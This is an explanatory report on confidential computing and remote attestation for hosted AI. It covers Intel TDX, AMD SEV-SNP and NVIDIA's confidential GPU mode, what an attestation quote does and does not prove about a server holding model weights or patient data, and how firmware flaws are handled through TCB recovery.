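# Confidential computing and remote attestation as a trust root for AI, and whether their architectural flaws can be patched

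## Confidential computing and the trust problem in hosted AI

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that let a program run on someone else's machine while hiding its code and data from the machine's operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project through which hardware and software vendors agree on standards, defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (reproduced in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The technique is about ten years old, but its use for AI is newer. It is used for AI because the company that trains a model, the customer with data for it and the company that owns the servers are often three different organisations.

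Suppose a developer runs a medical language model on a rented GPU server, and a hospital sends it patient records to summarize. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls this a three-way trust dilemma. The developer worries about theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because an administrator with full rights on the server can read them from memory and could run a copy elsewhere. The hospital worries that the server company's staff might look at the records during processing, and that the developer might keep or misuse them. The server company runs software it did not write, which may contain code that tries to break out into the rest of the machine.

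Encryption as most organisations use it protects data at rest and in transit, but not in use. The hospital can encrypt its records on their way to the server with TLS, the standard protocol for secure network connections, and the developer can encrypt the weights on the server's disk. But software must decrypt both before the processor can compute with them, and they then sit unencrypted in memory. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without any restriction.

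### Hashes, signatures and the trusted computing base

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Two people whose files have the same hash can therefore assume the files are identical. In confidential computing, a measurement is a hash of the code and configuration that the hardware loads at launch.

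A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. This check does not establish whose public key it is, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. The signer of a certificate needs a certificate too, and so on until the chain ends in a root certificate that the checker has decided in advance to accept.

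*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the chain of five certificates for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, from the key that signs the GPU's reports up to NVIDIA's own root. The checking software discards the copy of the root supplied by the GPU's driver and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root that would let a forged chain pass.

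Cloud providers usually rent out virtual machines. A hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, runs underneath the customers' operating systems and assigns memory and processor time to each. In a conventional setup, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read whatever the virtual machines have in memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region that the processor sets aside for a protected workload and isolates from all other software, whatever its privileges. Because a server's memory modules lie outside the processor package, an encryption engine in the memory controller also encrypts data on the way out and decrypts them on the way back, using a key that stays in the hardware. Data inside the package are unencrypted because the processor has to compute on them.

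The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine, it consists of the hardware, the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the customer's own software. ANSSI divides the TCB of a confidential workload into the manufacturer's part (the chip and its signed firmware) and the user's part (the code inside the enclave). Neither part includes the cloud provider's software. Removing that software from the TCB is most of the benefit of confidential computing, but the protection still depends heavily on how much code remains.

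### SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and the confidential GPU

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, isolate part of a single application. The programmer puts the sensitive part in an enclave, which the rest of the application, the operating system and the hypervisor cannot access. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that the enclave's pages are stored in a special memory region, the enclave page cache, and that a dedicated engine encrypts each page. The processor generates the keys at boot and never exposes them to software, so no other processor can decrypt the pages.

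Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time the domain gets, but it must go through the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in its own processor mode. When the hypervisor creates a domain, it picks an unused key number. The module then has the processor generate a new key for that number and assigns it to the domain, so each domain has its own key. The processor encrypts memory in 64-byte blocks, each with an extra bit that marks whether it belongs to a trust domain. Ordinary software that tries to read a marked block gets zeros.

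The TDX module is itself a large program. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a joint review by Google and Intel, reports that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0. The review found five vulnerabilities, one of which allowed a hostile hypervisor to compromise a trust domain completely. Intel told the reviewers that it has since fixed all five.

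AMD's counterpart is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). It also gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which is generated by a hardware random number generator and held in registers that software cannot read. A small security processor on the same chip manages the keys. The hardware uses a table recording the owner of each 4-kilobyte page to ensure that only the owner can write to it, because encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from overwriting a guest's memory with junk or an old copy of its contents. The aim, according to AMD (2020), is that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The hypervisor can still read a guest's pages, but only as ciphertext. AMD left those reads unchecked because it relied on the encryption to keep the contents secret.

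None of this protects the GPU, where a language model does nearly all its arithmetic. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPU, but the data must first be in a TDX or SEV virtual machine on the server's main processor. Gu and colleagues worked out the procedure by intercepting traffic between the driver and the hardware. The driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, negotiates a shared secret with a small processor on the GPU, and both sides derive session keys from it (44 on an H100, one for each purpose and direction). The virtual machine encrypts the weights or the patient records under one of these keys and puts the ciphertext in an unprotected buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU, and decrypts it into a part of its own memory that NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. A hardware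 firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses from the host, 1,042 still returned a value, and NVIDIA has not published what they are for.

The H100 does not encrypt its working memory. The weights are stored there in plaintext, behind the firewall, in memory stacks that are hard to probe because they share a package with the chip. Confidential mode also leaves the links between GPUs unprotected, which matters for models too large for one GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested hold 80. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for this generation encrypts traffic to the main processor but, for speed, not traffic between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's successor, the B100, encrypts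 both the memory and the links, but no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode when the paper appeared, so the paper has no measurements of the performance overhead.

These products were developed to protect progressively larger workloads. SGX suited programs small enough for a reviewer to read in full, but worked poorly for larger ones. ANSSI attributes the shift to virtual machines to poor performance on memory-hungry workloads, programming restrictions and the lack of GPU support. It adds that frameworks for packing whole applications into an enclave undid the advantage of a small TCB. Reprogramming could not remove the memory constraints, because the original SGX protected its pages against tampering, with an overhead that grew with the amount of memory, and did not let an enclave change its memory layout after startup. AMD introduced encryption of entire virtual machines in 2016.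 Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates processors with the basic version to 2017 and those with SEV-SNP to 2021. Intel introduced TDX with its fourth-generation Xeon server chips, and in the second version of SGX it gave up the original's memory integrity in return for speed and flexible memory. GPU support came last. NVIDIA's engineers recall in ACM Queue that they asked for the necessary features late in the H100's hardware development, and the company's white paper dates early access to July 2023 and general access to February 2024.

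### Who counts as an attacker

A threat model lists what an attacker may do and what the defender takes for granted. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make very similar assumptions about the host. Swidowski and colleagues list the hostile parties for Intel's TDX as the hypervisor, the host operating system, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), System Management Mode (a highly privileged processor mode for firmware), ordinary virtual machines, other trust domains and all other software outside the domain. AMD adds device drivers and plug-in devices such as network cards and disks, and assumes that all these components may be used together in an attack.

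Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who can interrupt a protected machine at any moment, call the TDX Module's functions in any order with invalid arguments, and give the guest false hardware descriptions, a false clock or bad random numbers. For GPUs, the attacker can also tamper with traffic on the PCIe link, flash the card's firmware, or detach a GPU and assign it to another virtual machine.

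AMD's versions before SEV-SNP assumed that the hypervisor was benign but had bugs. SEV-SNP was the first to assume that it could be actively malicious. The developer and the hospital need this stronger threat model because they worry about the operator itself, not only about an intruder on the operator's machines.

Confidential computing still requires the customer to trust the chip maker. A TDX customer relies on Intel to design and manufacture the processor, sign the firmware and run the service that issues certificates for its chips. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX Module, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, customers must still take Intel's word that the signed version was built from that code. If the machine has a confidential GPU, the customer also depends on NVIDIA, most of whose firmware is closed. ANSSI notes that the threat model excludes attacks by the manufacturer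 or anyone in its supply chain, and it puts any attacker powerful enough to coerce a supplier in the same class. The arrangement therefore offers some protection to a hospital that fears its cloud provider, but much less to one that fears the government of the country where the chip maker is based.

Vendors do not promise availability, because the hypervisor controls the machine's resources and can prevent a guest from running. AMD instead guarantees that the hypervisor can always take back control or terminate a guest without the guest's permission, which partly addresses the server company's own fear in the three-way dilemma. Protection against side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from patterns of activity without reading the data, is largely left to software, and AMD's model excludes several kinds of them outright. That exclusion is serious for AI. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is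 Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that recovered users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine. It did so by watching which parts of the processor's cache were used by the language model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for the model. AMD's model also excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, an exclusion that researchers dispute.

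An enclave does not fix weak passwords or a faulty database query in a hospital's application, and it does not stop a program designed to leak data. The hardware therefore protects the hospital less from the application's developer than from the company running the server. The developer's code runs inside the enclave and handles the records in plaintext. If it sends copies to the developer, memory encryption hides the copying from the host but does not prevent it. The hospital needs to know what the code does and have assurance that only that code is running.

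A customer cannot confirm that its workload is running in a trusted execution environment by asking the operator. In his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the executive director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, imagines giving a workload to a man he does not trust, who then tells him it is in such an environment. That report is worthless because it comes from the person the environment is supposed to guard against. The consortium's definition of confidential computing therefore requires the environment to be "attested", which means that the chip measures the workload and signs the result with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer.

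## What a remote attestation proves about an AI server

The developer of the medical model has encrypted its weights and copied the ciphertext to a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The developer still holds the decryption key on its own premises and wants to send it only to a virtual machine that runs the inference program the developer built and that the server company cannot look into. Remote attestation is the exchange of messages that lets the developer check whether the machine requesting the key meets both conditions.

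The usual names for the parties come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. This informational document defines terms but not message formats. One of its use cases is the release of a machine-learning model to a device. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. Here the attester is the virtual machine and the processor it runs on, and the relying party is the developer's key broker, a program that holds the key and controls who gets it. The verifier depends on two suppliers. The endorser, normally the chip maker, certifies the keys that sign evidence, and the reference value provider publishes the hashes that acceptable software should have. One company may fill several of these roles,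 and it matters a good deal which company fills each one.

### From launch to decision

Measurement starts before anyone asks for it. On a TDX machine, the TDX Module hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine and stores the result in a register called MRTD. Those contents are typically the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system. The firmware then hashes each further component before running it and adds the hash to one of four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. No software can set these registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend them, by the rule

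new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the new component),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. According to Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs*, the four registers typically cover the firmware's configuration, the operating system kernel, the boot options with the initial file system, and events that applications report later.

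The key broker first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. It hashes the nonce and the public key into REPORTDATA, a 64-byte field whose contents it chooses, and asks the TDX Module for a report. The module copies the registers and REPORTDATA into the report and adds a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret inside the processor. Nobody outside the machine has that secret, so a remote verifier cannot check the report directly. The report therefore goes to the quoting enclave, an Intel-signed SGX enclave that runs on the same machine but outside the virtual machine. The quoting enclave checks the authentication code and signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report, which Intel calls a quote, is then sent to the broker with the public key.

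*SoK: Attestation in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Fossati and Frost) notes that RFC 9334 leaves out of scope the local attestation that Intel's mechanism uses, so it cannot fully describe that mechanism. AMD's design doesn't need local attestation, because the security processor on the chip signs the report itself.

To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates. The provisioning certification key, which is unique to each processor, certifies the attestation key. Intel certifies the provisioning certification key under a root certificate that the verifier already holds. The verifier also downloads Intel's list of revoked certificates and its record of which firmware versions are up to date. Then it compares the measurements with their reference values.

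The relying party, here the broker, decides whether to trust the machine. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the attester, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. The broker may reject a machine with a valid quote, for instance because its firmware is one version behind. If the broker accepts, it encrypts the key to the weights with the public key it has just checked and sends it. Only the virtual machine that holds the private key can decrypt it.

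Each part of the quote closes off a different way of cheating the developer:

| Part of the quote | What it records | What a successful check rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Which attestation key signed, and who certified it | A quote that the server company invented, or one from a simulated processor |
| Nonce in REPORTDATA | The broker's random number | A genuine quote that somebody recorded last month and is replaying |
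| Public key in REPORTDATA | The key for the reply | A host that swaps in its own public key on the way |
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX Module | A modified or unexpected module |
| MRTD | Hash of the virtual firmware | Firmware with a back door |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Hashes of what the firmware started | Another kernel, or boot options that open a console for the operator |
| Debug attribute | Whether the machine runs in debug mode | A virtual machine that the host may inspect |
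| Firmware status | The processor's patch level | A processor that lacks the fixes for published flaws |

A nonce shows only that the signature is newer than the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older, since a device can measure itself at boot and sign the results only when a verifier requests them. Launch measurements normally work this way.

The developer can check the quote itself or send it to a service such as Intel Trust Authority, which returns the result as a signed token. RFC 9334 describes two models for passing evidence and results between the parties. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the attester's evidence to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier once and presents it to anyone who asks. The passport model saves everyone work, but the machine may have changed since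 the result was issued.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by a company that hosts such systems, describes how a provider can license a model to a customer. The provider encrypts a disk volume containing the weights, which the customer may store anywhere. The key goes to a broker, along with a policy that names the permitted program. The volume is decrypted only inside the confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights in memory as plaintext. If the customer's staff start a different program, or the same program with different arguments, the broker does not release the key. An employee therefore cannot write an application that decrypts the weights and saves them to disk.

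The broker is as sensitive as the keys it holds. NVIDIA tells customers to set one up in a trusted environment, and Confidential AI puts its broker in a confidential virtual machine.

The same company found that a launch measurement cannot cover its containers (packaged programs). Its system is a variant of Kubernetes, the widely used software for running containers across many machines, and it starts containers on virtual machines that are already running. Two containers with quite different programs on one virtual machine therefore have the same measurement, and a broker that checked only the measurement would give either of them the other's secrets. REPORTDATA has room for a container identifier, but software inside the measured machine has to supply it, because Confidential AI counts the Kubernetes control plane, which normally assigns identities, among the possible attackers.

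CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's assessment of confidential AI on Google Cloud, compares a key held by a broker with one that the virtual machine generates for itself. In the second case, a virtual TPM, which is a software imitation of the security chip in most PCs, seals the key to the machine's measurements, so that only the same virtual machine in the same state can recover it. This works without a network connection, but nobody outside can revoke the key, even after a break-in. With a broker, the developer can refuse the next request but cannot take a key back from a machine that already has it. According to NVIDIA, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, so a broker's decision can stand for as long as the machine keeps running.

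### The GPU's own report

A quote covers the processor and the virtual machine, but the weights end up in the GPU. The GPU therefore produces its own report so that the developer can check that it is genuine and in confidential mode. NVIDIA burns a private device identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues infer that only one small processor on the GPU can read this key.

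*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the H100 uses this key. At every boot, the GPU derives an attestation key pair from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the public half with the identity key. When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements. The verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, from the report. For each version, it fetches a reference integrity manifest, a file of expected hashes, and compares those hashes with the measurements in the report.

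NVIDIA signs and hosts these manifests. It also runs a verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which the company says runs in an attested enclave. A verifier on the customer's premises still has to get the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. For the GPU, NVIDIA is therefore the endorser, the reference value provider and, in most cases, the verifier.

The term "driver" measurements is confusing, and one customer asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* NVIDIA's documentation lists microcode that comes with the driver and runs on the GPU. The driver itself runs in the virtual machine's kernel, and CENSUS points out that the GPU's report gives no assurance about it. This is a serious omission if one checks only the GPU, because a tampered driver could sabotage the negotiation of session keys while the GPU kept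 producing valid reports.

The assurance about the driver has to come from the processor, which attests to the driver as part of the virtual machine's measured contents, so the two reports belong together and the processor's comes first. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, calls the processor the trust anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for the whole machine. In Intel's documented composite procedure (2026), a client sends a TDX quote and the GPU reports to Intel Trust Authority. Intel's service checks the quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own token. A single request can cover eight GPUs. The token gives one overall pass or fail for the GPUs, then shows for each one whether the nonce matches, the signature and certificates are valid, debugging is off, and the driver and VBIOS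 match their manifests. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) relies on the same pair of reports for the H100's successors. These GPUs also encrypt the links between them, so the check can cover a model spread over several GPUs. However, two valid reports do not by themselves show that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine.

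### What follows from a valid report, and what does not

If every check succeeds, the developer can conclude that a processor with a key certified by Intel signed the quote after the developer chose the nonce. The developer can also conclude that a TDX Module with the hash MRSEAM had launched a virtual machine whose initial contents have the hash MRTD, and that software in this virtual machine supplied the REPORTDATA. The runtime registers indicate which kernel and boot options were used, provided the firmware recorded them correctly. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware whose hashes are on NVIDIA's list.

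Even these conclusions assume that nobody else has the signing keys. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private half of each processor's provisioning certification key. Normally the holder of a key generates it alone and sends only the public half for certification, but Intel's processors do not work that way. Intel could therefore sign a falsified quote with a certificate chain that looks valid. CENSUS thinks this is unlikely, but customers have no way to check.

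Much of what a hospital or a developer wants to know can't be inferred from the quote. The hash identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is safe. A program that sends the patient records back to its developer still yields a valid quote, with the same hash that the developer published. A program with an accidental security hole also has a stable hash, which may even help an attacker look up which version is running and which holes it has.

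The measurements also date from startup. Suppose the virtual machine boots cleanly at nine, and at ten an attacker sends a malformed request that exploits a bug in its web server and takes over the process. If the hospital requests a new quote at eleven, with a new nonce, it gets the same MRTD as before. The runtime registers are also unchanged, unless a program inside the machine detected the intrusion and recorded it. More frequent attestation would reveal a reboot into different software, but not a running program that an attacker has taken over in memory.

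The evidence also does not show where the server is. A hospital may be legally required to keep records within its own country, and a provider may promise to do so. But if the provider starts the same image on the same type of server on another continent, every measurement is identical. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this limit in NVIDIA's attestation and proposes identifying individual GPUs by the timing of their memory and tying them to a place in the network.

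The last gap is that a quote does not show who holds the machine. Somebody could buy a used server with a genuine processor, put it in a garage and start the developer's published image. Its quote would be as good as one from a guarded data centre, even though the owner of the garage could attach probes to the circuit board for as long as he liked. Birkholz and colleagues make the general point that a company wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. They add that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same model held by someone else. They propose either a list of accepted devices or an endorser that the owner runs and that certifies only the owner's machines. A manufacturer's certificate is not enough, because it covers every chip the manufacturer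 has sold.

The quote also does not prove that it came from the machine at the other end of the client's connection, unless the protocol binds the quote to that connection.

### How a hash acquires a meaning

The hospital can judge the 48-byte MRTD it receives only if it knows which value to expect and what software has that value. Unmitigated Risk traces this problem back to the original TPM, a physical security chip that manufacturers shipped in millions of computers from the 2000s on. The TPM could report what a machine had booted, but nobody built a system for distributing the correct values and keeping them current, so hardly anyone could tell a good report from a bad one. Confidential computing has the same problem. Unmitigated Risk cites a December 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC in which 84 per cent of respondents named validating attestations as their top challenge. That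 month, a standard format for reference values was in its ninth draft at the IETF, but few vendors were publishing any values.

Reproducible builds connect a hash to source code. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because compilers insert dates and folder names and because the versions of tools and libraries differ. In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences, so anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical file with the same hash. A reviewer can read the source, compile it, and compare its hash with the measurement in a quote. CENSUS did this for Intel's quoting enclave, using Intel's build environment, in which a fixed version of Ubuntu and a package manager determine the version of every tool. The resulting hash matched that of the enclave Intel had signed. However, Intel's script reuses an old build environment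 if it finds one on the computer, and the output may then differ.

A developer could also publish a clean program for reviewers and run a slightly different one for a single hospital, with its own hash and valid quotes. To prevent this, the developer records the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can rewrite, and the hospital's software refuses any server whose measurement is not in the log. Apple does this for the servers that run its cloud AI. The developer can still run a bad program, but it has to log the program's hash publicly first, and reviewers may ask what the program is.

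The log shows the hospital that it is getting the same program as everyone else, and the reproducible build shows which source code the program came from. Somebody must still read that source. When the program is a virtual machine with a complete operating system, a reviewer can do little more than confirm that the components are standard and study the parts the developer added.

### What the cloud provider supplies

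Eisoldt and colleagues examined whether customers of the three largest cloud providers still have to trust them. They studied confidential virtual machines with AMD SEV-SNP on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, those with Intel TDX on Google Cloud, and Azure's confidential containers. For each, they asked which components the hardware measures, whether a customer can reproduce the measurements, and who collects and checks the evidence.

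Azure supplied the most attestation software of its own. Its virtual machines reached the AMD hardware only through a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software inside the protected machine. The paravisor fetched one attestation report at startup and stored it in a virtual TPM. Customers who asked for a report got this stored copy and could not put a nonce into it, so they had no proof that it was recent. The paravisor and virtual firmware were closed source, so although their hashes appeared in the evidence, nobody outside Microsoft could work out what the hashes should be. The virtual TPM signed its own later measurements with a key that Azure certified. Azure also offered a verifier that ran in an SGX enclave, but customers could check that enclave only against a value from Microsoft. For containers, Azure let customers set a policy on what could run and put a hash of the policy in the hardware's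 report, but the software that enforced the policy was also Microsoft's and closed source.

On AWS, the guest could request reports from the hardware and include its own nonce. AWS was also the only provider with open-source firmware that a customer could rebuild and compare. But the measurement covered only the firmware, not the operating system. Measuring the operating system would not have helped either, because an Amazon tool modified the customer's image before launch and the customer could not retrieve the modified image to compute its hash.

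Google's SEV-SNP machines allowed direct access to reports but ran closed firmware, for which Google published the reference values. Its TDX machines provided the best evidence for distinguishing a customer's machine by its contents, because their runtime registers can also record the operating system. Google's closed firmware fills those registers.

None of the offerings let customers verify the whole trusted computing base, so customers had to trust the provider in every case. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, this makes the products superfluous. That is fair when the customer's adversary is the provider as a company, as with German electronic patient records. Gematik, the body that certifies systems for these records, requires that the operator be technically unable to access the protected data. But the conclusion is too harsh for a customer who mainly fears a single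 dishonest administrator or an intruder in the hypervisor, because neither can alter Google's firmware without changing a hash that Google has published. AWS provides a weaker defence against them, since altering the operating system would not change the measurement.

The study names two possible causes: laws such as the American CLOUD Act, under which the authorities can demand customers' data from a provider, and many customers' inability to supply their own firmware. It also mentions that companies that pool their data often worry about each other and regard the provider as neutral. The analysis dates from early 2025, when Azure's TDX machines were only in preview and Microsoft was developing an open-source version of its paravisor that it had not yet deployed.

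### A test with TDX and an H100

CENSUS tested the whole procedure in the spring of 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's composite attestation did not yet work there, so the testers combined the CPU and GPU attestations by hand. A server program inside the virtual machine generated a key pair and a certificate, and put the client's nonce and a hash of the certificate into the TDX quote. The client checked the quote and then opened an encrypted connection, accepting only that certificate. Over this connection, it asked the server to attest the GPU. The server chose a second nonce, confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in development mode, and passed on the token from NVIDIA's service. The client uploaded its workload only after receiving this token. The order matters because the client relies on the server's report about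 the GPU, and it has reason to trust that report only after checking the server's code.

The testers also tried to predict the measurements. They packed an Ubuntu kernel, its initial file system and its boot options into a single file, worked out the expected values from the boot log, and compared them with the quote. The register for the kernel matched. They did not compute the register for the firmware's configuration in advance, because it varies more. They checked MRTD with a Google tool that works from a signed copy of the firmware, and it also matched. This is compatible with Eisoldt and colleagues' finding that customers cannot attest Google's firmware. A customer can confirm which file Google loaded, but nobody outside Google can say what the file does, because Google does not publish the source.

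Similarly, Intel had no procedure for rebuilding the TDX Module, and CENSUS had to treat MRSEAM as a black box. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel says is normal when Intel is the signer. On this machine, a customer could trace the quoting enclave to its source and check the kernel it had chosen. The customer had to trust Google and Intel for the firmware and the TDX Module, which control everything above them.

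Attestation and isolation otherwise worked largely as the vendors describe, but the evidence omitted one safeguard. After each reboot, the virtual machine has to switch the GPU to a "ready" state before any work can run, and the GPU's report does not record this state. CENSUS also found and reported a bug in Intel's verification service. The bug was not malicious, but it supports CENSUS's advice that a client should check the signature on a token from such a service and then compare the token's contents with the original quote, field by field. Otherwise the client is trusting a web service, when the purpose of the exchange was to let it trust the chip.

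## What counts as an architectural flaw and what counts as a patch

A quote can be trusted only if the chip that signs it can be trusted. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks in which a genuine processor signs a false report or leaks data it should protect. Researchers and journalists often call the underlying flaws architectural, which suggests that they can't be repaired, but they use the word for very different things. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) uses it for a missing write lock inside one AMD chip. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) uses it for an attack that AMD countered with new microcode, the replaceable low-level program that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) uses it for AMD's first encrypted virtual machines,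 which left the processor's registers unprotected until a later version encrypted them too.

The developer of the medical model needs to know what would repair a given flaw, who has to make the repair, and whether an attestation quote will show that they did. The label helps little with these questions.

### Kinds of flaw and kinds of remedy

Many of the reported flaws are mistakes in firmware or chip logic, where the product omits a check that the vendor's own specification calls for or implements it incorrectly. AMD specifies that only the owner of a memory page can write to it, so if a hypervisor writes to a guest's page, AMD has made a mistake somewhere. The five vulnerabilities that Google and Intel found in the TDX Module are mistakes of this kind too.

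A protocol can fail to achieve its stated goal even when every component works as specified. Attested TLS has a known flaw of this kind, with no chip defect for the manufacturer to correct. The client checks a genuine attestation quote and has a properly encrypted connection, but it has no proof that the two belong to the same machine.

Some attacks work because the design never included the protection that would stop them. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit that discards writes to a server's memory, so that the processor later reads old data as if they were new. Memory encryption in TDX, SEV-SNP and the current version of SGX keeps data secret but does not provide freshness, and old data still decrypt correctly. Intel knowingly left out freshness when it dropped the original SGX's protection against tampering.

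Vendors also exclude some attackers from the threat model. In one attack, researchers recorded encrypted data on the memory bus of a running server. AMD's October 2025 bulletin on it, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, confirms that the attack succeeded and announces no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In such a case, everyone agrees on the facts, and the dispute is over whether the exclusion is reasonable.

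These are reasons a weakness exists, and one attack can depend on several of them. DDRop depends both on the missing freshness and on somebody plugging a circuit into the server, which AMD's threat model excludes.

The remedies differ mainly in who has to act. The chip maker writes and signs a firmware update, including any new microcode, and the server company installs it. A protocol change requires new software at both ends of the connection, but the machines can stay as they are. New silicon takes years to arrive, and the server company then has to buy it. Physical and organisational controls, which cover guards, locked racks, staff vetting and rules about how the operator configures its machines, can start immediately, but a distant customer can seldom check them from an attestation quote.

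| Flaw | Firmware update | Changed protocol | New silicon | Physical or organisational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in firmware or chip logic | The usual repair, if the faulty part accepts updates | Lets relying parties refuse unrepaired machines | Necessary if the fault is in read-only memory, fuses or wiring | A stopgap, such as switching off the affected feature |
| Protocol that misses its goal | Seldom relevant | The repair | Seldom relevant | Makes it harder to get hold of a machine that an attacker could use |
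| Property the design never had | May block some uses of the gap | May detect some consequences | The repair, usually at a cost in speed or capacity | Limits who can exploit the gap |
| Attacker the design excludes | May make the attack more laborious | May restrict acceptance to known machines | Helps only if the vendor widens its threat model | What the vendor assumes is in place |

The table is a starting point, and some cases depart from it. For instance, AMD once dealt with a mistake in read-only memory by changing a version number, even though such a mistake seems to require new silicon.

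### TCB recovery, from version 7 to version 8

Suppose the rented server's security firmware is at version 7, and a researcher finds a bug in it that lets a hostile hypervisor read protected memory. The vendor responds with TCB recovery, which restores trust in the machine by replacing the firmware and then refusing evidence from the old version.

1. The researcher reports the bug privately, and the chip maker writes corrected firmware.
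2. The chip maker signs the new firmware and raises its security version number, a counter in the firmware, from 7 to 8.
3. The server company installs version 8. On AMD machines, it normally replaces the firmware image on the motherboard and restarts, although AMD also allows some updates on a running system.
4. The machine's evidence now reports version 8, and the chip maker supplies a matching certificate.
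5. Verifiers raise their minimum from 7 to 8 and reject any evidence with a lower number.

People usually use "patch" to mean the first three steps, but protection against a hostile operator depends on the fifth. The chip maker's signature on version 7 remains valid, so a dishonest server company can ignore the update, or install it and later go back. Suppose two hospitals use this company, and only the first has raised the minimum version it accepts. The company starts a machine with version 7. The first hospital's software rejects version 7 and sends nothing. The second hospital's software confirms that the processor is genuine, the measurements are right, the nonce is fresh and the version is acceptable. It then sends the patient records, and the hypervisor reads them. The patch doesn't protect the second hospital, even if every honest server runs version 8.

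When verifiers start rejecting version 7, they cut off every honest server that still runs it, so there is pressure to wait until most operators have updated. The 2022 study SGX.Fail found vulnerable SGX machines that still counted as trusted months after the flaws had become public.

Raising the minimum version does not protect secrets that were already exposed. If the server company read the key to the weights while the machine ran version 7, it can still copy the weights, and a new key would protect only the next model. The same is true of patient records. The developer may never learn whether a theft took place, because an attack that only reads memory need not leave a trace in any later quote.

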